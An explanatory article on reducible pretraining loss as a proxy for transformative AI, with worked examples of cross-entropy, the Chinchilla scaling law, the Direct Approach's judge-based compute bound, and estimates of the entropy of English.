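# Reducible pretraining loss as a proxy for transformative AI capability

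## What is reducible pretraining loss, and how do forecasts use it?

Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts text. Some of the loss comes from the text itself, since no predictor could guess every next word. The rest is the reducible loss, the gap between the model's loss and that of the best possible predictor on the same text. Since 2021 a few forecasters have used loss to estimate when AI will match people at intellectual work, or when it will become transformative, meaning that its wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. They choose a target loss, estimate when models will reach it, and take that as the date when AI will have the ability. The method assumes that a given loss corresponds to a given ability, which is hard to check.

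Developers build a modern language model in two stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the larger stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing and code, which produces a base model. Post-training covers everything after that, including fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a high score on tasks such as coding. Pretraining loss is measured on the base model, so it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, as Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. On that account, loss covers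 one of three ingredients, and a forecaster who relies on it has to make assumptions about the other two.

### Scoring a sentence by hand

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". One feeds the model "I really like", looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and does the same for the earlier tokens. The table shows invented probabilities for this sentence, starting from the second word.

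| Text so far | True next token | Probability | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The average of the last column, 2.84, is the cross-entropy loss. It is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A model that gave every true token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 17, so the model did as well as if it had picked at random among 17 equally likely tokens at each step. Writers use the two names loosely because each number can be computed from the other. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes "perplexity (or, equivalently, cross-entropy loss)" as a shared metric for AI developers, and the values on OpenAI's chart are log-perplexities,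 or losses.

Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the rule that cuts text into tokens. Suppose another model splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", and gives "choc" a probability of 0.02 and then "olate" a probability of 1. Its predictions are no better, but the same total loss of 8.52 nats is now spread over four tokens instead of three, so the loss per token drops to 2.13 and the perplexity to 8.4. Bits per byte removes this artefact by dividing the total loss in bits by the length of the raw text in bytes. Here the total is 12.3 bits and the three words with their spaces take up 22 bytes, so both models score 0.56 bits per byte.

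Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that a token's negative log-probability, in bits, is the least space needed to store it so that anyone with the same model can recover it. On long texts, a technique called arithmetic coding comes within a couple of bits of the sum of these values. The 22 bytes take up 176 bits when stored plainly, but only about 12 when compressed using the model. Predicting text well and compressing it well are therefore the same task. Pachocki's case for loss starts from this equivalence, arguing that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data.

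### Which part can shrink

Let p be the true distribution of the text and q the model's distribution. The loss is then the cross-entropy H(p, q), and information theory splits it in two:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, the average surprise when predicting with the true distribution p. KL(p‖q), the KL divergence, is the extra surprise from predicting with q instead. It is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. It is zero when p and q match and positive otherwise.

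A biased coin shows how loss splits into entropy and KL divergence. Barnett (2021), in *Forecasting progress in language models*, calculates that a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.469 bits per flip. A model that gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each has a loss of exactly 1 bit per flip on this coin, and the KL divergence is the difference, 0.531 bits. Training can remove those 0.531 bits by moving the model's probability for heads to 0.9, but it can't lower the loss further because the rest is the coin's entropy. Likewise, training on text changes the model's distribution q but not the text's true distribution p, so only the KL term can fall. The KL term also measures evidence, since it equals the average log-odds per token that an ideal judge reading real text would gain in favour of p over q.

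Nobody can write down the true probabilities for text, as one can for a coin, so researchers can't measure reducible loss directly. Instead, they measure the total loss and subtract an estimate of the floor. Both numbers depend on which text is used. Developers usually report loss on a mixture of many kinds of writing held out of training. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *Paloma* to test fit on separate domains, rather than assume that perplexity on one distribution carries over to others.

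### The scaling law, worked for Chinchilla

The usual estimate of the floor comes from a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the losses of many training runs. An early example, from Kaplan and colleagues (2020) in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had no floor: every term shrank towards zero as models and training runs grew, so that a large enough model would in the end predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added one. They trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and fitted

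L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues say should correspond to the entropy of natural text. The term in N is the penalty for a model of finite size, and the term in D the penalty for finite training. Their printed constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

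The team then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting these into the formula gives:

- floor: E = 1.69
- size penalty: 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 ≈ 0.083
- data penalty: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 0.163

The sum is about 1.94 nats per token, of which about 0.25 is reducible. Total loss can be a misleading guide to progress because nearly seven-eighths of it is irreducible. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data takes about a hundred times the compute. According to the formula, this lowers total loss by only 6%, to 1.81, but halves the reducible loss.

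Because reducible loss is total loss minus E, any error in E carries over to it in full. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the formula to data they recovered from one of the original plots and estimated E at 1.82. With their constants, Chinchilla's total loss hardly changes, to 1.97, but its reducible loss drops from 0.25 to 0.16. An estimate of E for one dataset also doesn't carry over to another. A fit to the web corpus C4 in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) implies an E of about 1.87.

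### From compute to economic effect

A forecast based on loss depends on a chain of inferences. The forecaster predicts how much compute developers will use and converts it into a loss with a scaling law. From the loss, they infer the model's ability at downstream tasks, meaning anything other than predicting text, such as taking an exam, doing a coding job or writing a proof. Finally, they infer from that ability that research will speed up or economic output will grow.

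Predicting loss from compute is the best tested of these steps, but it is not reliable over long extrapolations. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula describes the Chinchilla dataset well when fitted to all of it. When fitted only to the smaller runs, the formula predicted the larger ones less well, and the errors grew with the gap in compute. Forecasts of transformative AI extrapolate much further. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) explicitly assume that the scaling law holds across many more orders of magnitude than anyone has tested.

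Most of the dispute is about the next step, from predicted loss to capability. A scaling law predicts only loss, not whether the model can debug a program. Raschka makes the same point about OpenAI's chart, which measures next-token prediction rather than success at tasks, but finds it striking how well the numbers still track perceived real-world performance. The match is likely to be imperfect because loss is an average over a whole body of text, so it can fall when a model gets better at predicting recipes and forum posts without improving at chemistry.

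A model's economic effect depends on factors that loss doesn't measure, as well as on its abilities. Barnett conceded in 2021 that a human-level language model might be too expensive to use widely, and that slow deployment and regulation could delay its effects. Research also requires somebody to run experiments as well as write them up.

### How forecasters have chosen a target

The earliest of the three approaches was to forecast when language models would reach human-level perplexity. Barnett collected the best published results on several text-prediction benchmarks, fitted straight lines to them over time, and calculated when the lines would reach the entropy of English. Claude Shannon had estimated that entropy at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character in the early 1950s, and Barnett tried values from 0.4 to 0.8. At 0.6, one of two ways of fitting the lines gave a mean crossing date of December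 2024. The model therefore put the crossing in the mid-2020s, with substantial uncertainty, but Barnett concluded more loosely that either the trends would soon break down or human-level language models would likely arrive within a decade or two.

This target equates human-level performance with a KL divergence of zero, which, as Barnett noted, would strictly be superhuman. A straight-line extrapolation of loss also reaches the floor on a definite date, whereas in the Chinchilla formula A/N^α and B/D^β only approach zero, so a model would need infinite compute to reach it.

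Barnett and Besiroglu therefore moved the target to slightly above the irreducible loss. They asked how low the reducible loss must be before a skilled judge can no longer reliably tell the model's output from human work over a long stretch, such as the length of a scientific paper. They assume that a model indistinguishable from a competent person must also be competent. They accept that a model can be competent without seeming human, since a program can play superb Go in a plainly inhuman way. Their compute estimate is a soft upper bound because a model might become transformative well before it could pass for human at such length.

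Pachocki's approach takes landmarks from a lab's own record instead of relying on a theory of human level. OpenAI's curve shows the loss of 13 base models on a fixed held-out set from the company's codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR. Pachocki says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that further transformative capabilities should follow between 0.68 and 0.70. These values can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94, which is for different text and a different tokenizer. They are also total losses, not reducible ones. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki concedes four difficulties in his post: the floor is unknown, labs' figures are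 hard to compare, loss is far removed from evaluations one could act on, and it misses advances outside pretraining.

### Ranking, threshold and forecast claims

The claim that loss is a good proxy for ability may mean any of three things, and people easily take evidence for one as evidence for all three.

The ranking claim is that a model with lower loss is more capable. Kaplan relies on something close to it in calling loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. A clear counterexample would be a model that had lower loss than another but was worse at the tasks people care about.

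The threshold claim is that a given loss marks the same ability in every model, regardless of who trained it or when. This is a much stronger claim, and there is already evidence against it. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models with publicly available weights. The study used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Among models with the same base-model perplexity, the score rose over time at 52% of the pace of the open-weight frontier. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. If it does, a threshold can hold only for a stated period and a stated standard of post-training.

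The forecast claim is that one can name in advance which ability will appear at a loss no model has yet reached. In a response to OpenAI's chart, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss values. Pachocki identified the mathematics landmark at 0.76 afterwards. The window from 0.68 to 0.70 is a real prediction, but "further transformative capabilities" is so broad that it would be hard to tell if the prediction had failed.

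A target loss for transformative AI depends on the forecast claim, because no one has yet observed the relevant ability at any loss. It also depends on the threshold claim, unless the forecaster allows for changes in post-training. The evidence people offer most often is a close correlation between loss and benchmark scores among existing models, which bears mainly on the ranking claim.

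## How does the Direct Approach turn a loss into a human-level threshold?

In the Direct Approach, Barnett and Besiroglu set a target loss by calculating how much text a skilled judge needs to tell a model's writing from a person's. The lower the reducible loss, the more text the judge needs, and the target is the loss at which a whole scientific paper is no longer enough. A scaling law then converts the target loss into training compute.

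### The premise and the upper bound

The Direct Approach assumes that a model is competent at a task if a judge can't tell its work from a competent human's. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a post about the paper, Barnett argues that any defect in the model's competence would help the judge tell them apart. Suppose a model writes software that looks professional but fails to compile more often than professional software does. A judge who tries to compile it will notice, and so can still distinguish the model from a professional.

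Barnett and Besiroglu define k-performance as the average number of samples a judge needs to reliably distinguish a model from a human expert at the same task. In their example, a chess program has a k-performance of 250 moves relative to a grandmaster. Most games end well before move 250, so a grandmaster could rarely identify the program from a single game, and the program probably plays at grandmaster strength or better. For language models, one sample is one token, and the task they care most about is writing scientific papers.

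A model can be competent without seeming human, so developers may find ways to automate research that take less compute than imitating human writing to this standard. The compute estimate is therefore only an upper bound, and Barnett says he is not predicting how developers will build transformative models.

The bound is soft because it depends on some very uncertain inputs. Epoch AI, which published the paper, thinks the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, provided that models of this general type remain the dominant approach. Epoch's later forecasting model allows for this possible overestimate by moving every estimate of training compute closer to 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the scale of the largest training run at the time. It shrinks each estimate's distance from 10^25 on a logarithmic scale to five-sevenths of the original, so 10^32 FLOP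 becomes 10^30.

### How much text an ideal judge needs

The calculation uses the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald described in 1945. A hypothetical judge knows both the true distribution of human text, p, and the model's distribution, q. The judge starts with even odds on who wrote a text and reads it one token at a time. For each token, the judge adds log(p/q) to a running total, using the probabilities that p and q assign to that token given all the earlier ones. This total is the log-odds that a person wrote the text.

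The judge stops when confidence in either answer reaches a level g, which happens when the total rises to log(g/(1−g)) or falls to the negative of that value. At 90% confidence, the limits are ±2.20, since the natural log of 9 is 2.20.

Now suppose a person did write the text. The judge stops at the correct limit with probability g and at the wrong one with probability 1−g, so the average total at the stop is about (2g−1) log(g/(1−g)). Each token adds KL(p‖q) on average. A result known as Wald's identity says that the average total equals the average number of tokens multiplied by the average gain per token. Dividing gives

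tokens for an ideal judge ≈ (2g−1) log(g/(1−g)) / KL(p‖q)

The numerator is 1.76 at 90% confidence and 4.50 at 99%. In the ideal case, the KL divergence equals the reducible loss, so halving that loss doubles the text the judge needs.

However, pretraining loss gives the evidence per token, KL(p‖q), only when a person wrote the text. When the model wrote it, the evidence per token is KL(q‖p), which pretraining loss doesn't measure. The two values are close if p and q nearly match everywhere. If a model occasionally writes something that no person would write, KL(q‖p) can be much larger, and the judge will then identify the model from fewer tokens than its loss implies.

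### The slowdown factor and a worked example

Human judges miss much of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that people update in the same direction as the ideal judge but more slowly, by a constant slowdown factor. With a slowdown of 50, each token shifts a person's log-odds by a fiftieth of the ideal amount. The average update is the same if the person notices only 2% of the evidence and weighs that part perfectly. The formula for a human judge is then

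tokens for a human judge ≈ slowdown × (2g−1) log(g/(1−g)) / KL(p‖q)

Under the 2022 constants, Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.25 nats. At 90% confidence, an ideal judge would need 1.76/0.25, or about 7 tokens, to identify its writing. A person with a slowdown of 50 would need about 350 tokens, roughly a short blog post.

For a 10,000-token paper, one runs the calculation backwards. The reducible loss must be 1.76 × 50 / 10,000, or about 0.0088 nats per token, which is one twenty-eighth of Chinchilla's. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when the size penalty makes up β/(α+β) of the reducible loss, here 45%, and the data penalty makes up the rest. This gives:

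- size: 406.4/N^0.34 = 0.00397, so N ≈ 5.4 × 10^14 parameters
- data: 410.7/D^0.28 = 0.00482, so D ≈ 4.1 × 10^17 tokens
- compute: 6ND ≈ 1.3 × 10^33 FLOP

The result is a little over two billion times Chinchilla's training compute of 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and it is very sensitive to the inputs. If developers divide compute optimally between model size and data, reducible loss scales as compute to the power of −0.154, so cutting this loss tenfold takes about three million times the compute. The table shows how the result changes with the slowdown or the required length, with confidence still at 90%.

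| Slowdown | Required length (tokens) | Target reducible loss (nats) | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10,000 | 0.044 | 4 × 10^28 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.0088 | 1 × 10^33 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.0018 | 5 × 10^37 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 0.00088 | 4 × 10^39 |

The confidence level also matters. Raising it from 90% to 99% cuts the required compute by a factor of about 450. A judge who must be more certain needs more text, so a model with a higher loss can pass as human for the length of a paper.

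### How wide is the estimate?

Barnett and Besiroglu took their inputs from guesses by Epoch staff. The 15th and 85th percentiles are about 10 and 289 for the slowdown, and about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens for the required length. Pairing the high slowdown with the short length gives about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than the largest training run at the time used, while pairing the low slowdown with the long length gives about 10^45 FLOP.

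Their chart of the full distribution runs from 10^5 to 10^65 FLOP. If the two inputs vary independently and the scaling constants stay fixed, the median is near 10^35 and the middle 90% covers about 23 orders of magnitude. Ajeya Cotra's earlier "biological anchors" forecast estimated compute needs by comparison with living things, and Barnett had criticised it as relatively uninformative because its range covered more than 20 orders of magnitude. The Direct Approach has fewer inputs, but its range is about as wide.

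Some of the distribution's probability also fell on amounts of compute that developers had already used without producing transformative AI. Barnett and Besiroglu removed most of this probability with another statistical model, and say they had no principled method for the update.

Barnett reached his own central estimate, 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, more intuitively. He suggested asking over what length Chinchilla can reason coherently. Someone who thinks it can do so for a tweet but not for a short blog post would choose a slowdown of at least 10 but below 50. This method is easy to apply, but it estimates the length over which a model stays coherent, whereas the definition uses the length over which a trained judge fails to identify the model.

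Epoch's forecasting model turns the compute estimate into a date by adding projections of spending, hardware and algorithms. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reported the model's default median as 2036, and Epoch has also published a median of 2029. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* started from a version with a median of 2033. Raising the required length tenfold moved the median to 2057, while using a slowdown of only 2 to 5 moved it to 2076. In a related version, refitting the scaling constants lowered the median compute estimate from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP.

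### Has anyone measured the slowdown?

No published experiment appears to have measured the slowdown factor. Epoch calls it perhaps the most subjective of the inputs, and its default median of 53 comes from an internal poll. Barnett and Besiroglu describe an experiment that could measure it, in which volunteers would see a text one word at a time and signal when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. The experimenters would reward them for speed and for being right about 90% of the time. Comparing their speed with the ideal judge's would give the slowdown factor, and repeating the test with different models would show whether the factor is constant.

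The closest published experiment predates the Direct Approach. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) showed people passages from the web and from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Readers saw 16 tokens and guessed whether a machine had written them, then guessed again each time the length doubled, up to 192 tokens. University students who had first worked through ten examples were right on 71.4% of the full passages. The best students reached 85% or more, while untrained online workers stayed near 50%.

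The experiment didn't estimate the KL divergence, but the Chinchilla formula gives a very rough figure. For a model with 774 million parameters, the size used, the size penalty alone is 0.39 nats. An ideal judge would then reach 90% confidence within about five tokens. The students had not reached 90% accuracy after 192 tokens, which suggests a slowdown factor at least in the tens. The formula comes from different text and a different tokenizer, and the students read a fixed length instead of stopping when they were sure, so this supports only the order of magnitude of Epoch's guess.

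The same experiment is evidence against a constant slowdown. Ippolito and colleagues generated text from GPT-2 in several ways, including top-k sampling, which picks each token from only the 40 most likely. People found the top-k text the hardest to tell from human writing (64% accuracy), but a trained classifier found it the easiest (88%). For text sampled from the model's full distribution, people scored 71% and the classifier 79%. If people were just slower versions of an ideal judge, the text with the strongest evidence should have been the easiest for them too.

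According to Ippolito and colleagues, people are better at noticing errors of meaning, while classifiers are better at detecting statistical quirks. This partly helps the Direct Approach, because errors of meaning are better evidence about competence than an overuse of common words is. But the KL divergence includes both kinds of evidence, so two models with the same reducible loss could fool people for very different lengths of text if one makes errors of meaning and the other has only statistical quirks.

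The slowdown also depends on who is judging. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that people could tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones with only 52% accuracy. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), people with little experience of such tools did about as badly, but frequent users were highly accurate. *Real or Fake Text?* (2022) found that people also get better with practice at spotting where a text switches from human to machine writing. Barnett and Besiroglu have trained experts in mind, so the lower slowdowns apply, which raises the compute estimate.

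Software can get closer to the ideal judge. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, built tests that use a model's own token probabilities, and proved that the error rates fall exponentially with the length of the text. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) derives a minimum text length for detectors of this general kind. Barnett and Besiroglu let the judge use any tools, arguably including such detectors. But with a slowdown of 1, the 10,000-token paper would require about 10^44 FLOP. A bound that high is useless for forecasting, and much of the evidence behind it would be unrelated to scientific ability.

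The choice of judge is a difficulty for the method. If a strong judge can't distinguish the model's text from human text, it is safe to conclude that the model is competent, but the bound on the compute required is enormous. Using a weaker judge reduces this bound, but that judge may overlook defects that matter.

### The assumptions that carry the weight

The forecaster Nuño Sempere called the approach elegant in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. He described its output as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, and most of his objections concern the conditions.

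One of these is the constant slowdown. Someone who updates too slowly will almost never be wrong when they reach 90% confidence. Sempere points out that such a person could notice this and start updating faster. He suspected that people also take some clues to point the wrong way, which would be a more serious flaw. A person who notices 2% of the evidence and one who notices all of it but misreads 49% of the small clues both move towards the truth at a fiftieth of the ideal rate on average. But when they are 90% confident, the person who notices little is right nine times in ten, while the one who misreads clues is right only about half the time.

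Sempere also questioned the assumption that the judge's total stops almost exactly at the limit. A model could be nearly perfect apart from rare, obvious tells, as some image generators were when drawing hands. Suppose one token in a thousand of human text is a kind that the model produces 8,000 times less often, and the two are otherwise alike. The reducible loss is then about 0.008 nats, and the formula gives 220 tokens as the length an ideal judge needs. But the evidence comes in rare, large pieces, so the judge actually needs about 890 tokens on average. Sempere expected this assumption to cause little error, but a fourfold change in length changes the compute estimate by nearly four orders of magnitude.

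The formula for language also treats text as stationary and ergodic. Stationary means that the statistics don't drift through the text, and ergodic means that one can learn the statistics of the whole source from a single long enough sample. Under these assumptions, the average evidence per token settles to a single value, which one can calculate from the loss. Barnett and Besiroglu admit that natural language has neither property, since a word can depend on others arbitrarily far back, but they consider the assumptions a useful approximation. Sempere wondered whether the approximation would fail for texts that contain new discoveries. A reader of Barnett's post argued that it hides much of the difficulty, because what people write depends on events outside the text, and that it probably makes the forecasts too early.

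Radvand and colleagues proved their results for text in which every token depends on all the earlier ones, so dependence between tokens is not in itself the problem. The weaker step is applying an average from one body of text to another. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to general web text, whereas the threshold is for scientific papers. In the discussion under Barnett's post, a reader objected that loss and its scaling differ between domains, and that the fitted floor might reflect a type of model and its training data instead of the entropy of language. Barnett basically agreed but didn't think the objections were devastating. He said the floor should approach the true entropy if the class of models is broad enough, though limits such as the length of text a model can take in might prevent this. He also said he would prefer a scaling law for scientific text but had no data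 for one.

The scaling law also has to hold far beyond the runs used to fit it. The worked example extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude of compute from Chinchilla, to a model trained on about 290,000 times as much text. The fitted law has no term for running out of text, and Convergence Analysis asks whether data will become a bottleneck before training reaches that scale.

The least certain assumption is that the horizon should be the length of a paper. Barnett and Besiroglu say the required length may add more uncertainty than the scaling law. Epoch used the length of an average scientific paper, which it puts at about 5,600 tokens. One reader pointed out that the equations of physics are very short, though finding them takes far more reasoning than their length suggests. Another objected that an important paper goes beyond everything in the training data, so the method might measure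 only the ability to restate known results coherently. Barnett called this a good point, but replied that he wanted to estimate how hard it is to train a model that thinks reliably over long stretches, and that existing models could already write original poetry. A model that writes papers indistinguishable from human ones might still be unable to do the research.

Barnett says his method depends on how well people can tell the finished texts apart and has almost nothing to do with how well they predict text. He was replying to readers who took the threshold to be the loss that a person would achieve at predicting text. That would be a strange target, since *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) found that even small models beat people at this.

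Barnett and Besiroglu proposed checking the method on tasks that computers have already mastered, such as noughts and crosses, chess and Go. The check would compare the calculated compute bound for human-level play with the compute that successful programs actually used. They acknowledged that nobody had yet tested the method empirically. Barnett thought the framework would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, though he hoped it could be a better foundation than the existing models. He also conceded in the discussion that he had assumed, without defending it, that transformative effects would follow once models could reason as well as people.

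## How well is the irreducible loss of text known?

Nobody has measured the irreducible loss of text. Predicting real text gives only an upper bound, since the irreducible loss can't be higher than the loss of the best predictor so far. Any lower estimate requires either an assumption about how people guess or an extrapolation to models that don't exist. Published figures for English run from about 0.6 to 1.75 bits per character, and one conjecture puts the irreducible loss at zero.

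### Guessing, betting and compressing

The oldest of these estimates comes from Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. A random choice among 26 letters has an entropy of 4.7 bits. Knowing how common each letter is lowers this to 4.14 bits, and knowing the two preceding letters lowers it to about 3.3. There were no tables of letter frequencies for longer contexts, so Shannon used a person's knowledge of English instead.

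A person guessed the next character of an unfamiliar passage, choosing among 26 letters and a space, and kept guessing until they got it right. The passages came from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. In the test with the most context, the person knew the preceding 100 letters and guessed correctly on the first try in 80 of 100 cases and on the second in 7.

A list of how many guesses each letter took carries the same information as the text, because an identical twin of the guesser could turn the numbers back into letters. The entropy of these guess numbers is therefore an upper bound on the entropy of the text. It tends to be too high because a guess number doesn't record confidence. Someone whose first guess is right 80% of the time might be 80% sure of every letter, or certain of most letters and torn between several for the rest. The text is more predictable in the second case. Shannon's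 lower bound assumes an extreme version of the second case, in which all the letters that could come next are equally likely. With 100 letters of context, the upper bound was 1.3 bits per character and the lower bound was 0.6.

Shannon proved the lower bound only for an ideal guesser, though he calculated roughly that the bound's slack more than offset human mistakes. He also warned of considerable sampling error and expected structure across paragraphs and chapters to lower the entropy further. Matt Mahoney later tested where the true entropy falls between such bounds, using a simple letter model whose entropy he could calculate. It was 86% of the way from the lower bound to the upper with one letter of context, and 66% with five. Assuming less than 60% for real English, he estimated from Shannon's bounds that its entropy is about 1 bit or less.

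Betting gives a tighter bound than guessing because a bet's size shows how confident the gambler is. Suppose a gambler spreads all their capital over the 27 characters before each one appears, and the winning bet pays 27 times the stake. If the capital grows by a factor of about 11.35 per character, the entropy is at most log₂(27/11.35), or 1.25 bits per character. Cover and King reached this figure in 1978 using Shannon's text, according to *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996). In 2019, Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii repeated the original guessing game with online workers, collected 172,954 guesses and estimated 1.22 bits. They also found that small samples tend to underestimate the entropy, and that a stable estimate may need about a thousand guesses at each context length, ten times as many as Shannon had.

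A statistical model can replace the human guesser. In 1992, researchers at IBM trained one on 583 million words of text to predict each word from the two before it. Its loss was 1.75 bits per character on a separate collection of almost 6 million characters. They hoped this would be the first of a series of steadily decreasing upper bounds on the irreducible loss.

Compression programs give another kind of bound. In 2016, Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski compressed 20 collections of text in six languages, the largest of them 7.8 gigabytes, and extrapolated the results to unlimited length. They concluded that the entropy rate, the average entropy per character given everything before it, is greater than zero but about 20% lower than estimates without extrapolation. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, point out that a compressor of this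 kind has to learn the language from the text it is compressing. A language model has learned the language in advance, which is closer to what people usually mean by the entropy of English.

In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used Meta's Llama-3.3-70B in this way on 925 Reddit stories. The model's average loss was 2.56 nats per token. If any of the stories were in its training data, this figure could be too low to be an upper bound, because memorization would have reduced the loss.

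They also tried to derive the rate from the structure of stories. In their theory, a story divides at random into at most four chunks, each chunk divides again, and so on down to single tokens. The entropy of these random trees is about 2.5 nats per token, close to Llama's loss. But Llama's loss is only an upper bound on the entropy rate, so the theory would no longer fit if a better model achieved a clearly lower loss on the same stories.

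### Chinchilla's floor in bits per character

These figures are per character, but Chinchilla's fitted floor, E = 1.69, is in nats per token. Multiplying by 1.44 converts it to 2.44 bits per token. Scheibner and colleagues counted between 3.6 and 4.8 characters per token, depending on the tokenizer and the text. Chinchilla's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens was small by current standards, so its tokens were probably a little shorter than those of newer models on similar text. At 4.1 to 4.4 characters per token, E is about 0.55 to 0.6 bits per character.

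| Estimate | Method | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon | Guessing, with 100 letters of context | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Cover and King | Betting | at most 1.25 |
| IBM, 1992 | Three-word model | at most 1.75 |
| Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii | Guessing by online workers | 1.22 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Llama's loss, at 3 to 4 characters per token | at most 0.9 to 1.2 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Scaling law, extrapolated | 0.55 to 0.6 |
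| Besiroglu and colleagues | Refitted scaling law, extrapolated | 0.6 to 0.65 |

The fitted floors are therefore at the bottom of Shannon's range. This agreement is weak evidence that the floors are right, because the texts differ. Shannon's passages came from one book and had no capitals, digits or punctuation. Chinchilla's training data was 55% scraped web pages and 30% books, and the rest was news, computer code and Wikipedia. Chinchilla could also use far more than 100 letters of context, which should lower its loss.

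### Why a fitted E is not the entropy of language

In the derivation by Hoffmann and colleagues, the irreducible loss E is the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve on one distribution of text, given at most a fixed number of earlier tokens. This loss is averaged over all positions in that window, including the first few tokens, which are hard to predict because almost nothing comes before them. Even a perfect estimate of E would therefore be higher than the entropy rate of the same text. Writers on scaling laws often equate the two, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes E as corresponding to the entropy of natural text.

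Results on images show how much the irreducible loss depends on how the data is divided into tokens. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) fitted separate scaling laws to web photographs at several resolutions. It also tested a coarse and a fine encoding, each of which turns a 64×64 image into a shorter list of tokens. Multiplying the fitted irreducible loss per token by the number of tokens gives the irreducible loss for a whole image.

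| Version of the image | Tokens | Floor per token (nats) | Floor per image (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 pixels | 192 | 3.12 | 599 |
| 16×16 pixels | 768 | 2.64 | 2,028 |
| 32×32 pixels | 3,072 | 2.20 | 6,758 |
| 64×64, coarse code | 256 | 3.99 | 1,021 |
| 64×64, fine code | 1,024 | 3.07 | 3,144 |

As the resolution rises, the irreducible loss per token falls because neighbouring pixels resemble each other more, but the irreducible loss per image rises more than tenfold. Both numbers depend on how the photographs are recorded, so neither is the entropy of photographs in general.

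Henighan and colleagues estimated the irreducible loss of video at 1.01 nats per token by extrapolating over model size and 0.95 by extrapolating over compute. For computer-generated mathematics problems, the two methods gave 0.28 and 0.14, although the results should be equal. The team suspected that a training setting had distorted the compute fit. They did not fit an irreducible loss for language, and wrote that even the largest models of the time could not yet give a meaningful estimate of its entropy.

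Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues did fit a floor for language, but it lies below the losses used to fit it. The colour scale on the plot from which Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data runs from 2.00 to 5.00 nats, so a floor of 1.69 or 1.82 is an extrapolation that depends on the assumed shape of the curve. This makes the estimate sensitive to small changes in the inputs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) added or subtracted up to about 40 million parameters from every model's size, to imitate the choice of whether to count the parameters that store the vocabulary. When they refitted the curve, the estimated floor, E, moved from 1.565 to 1.897.

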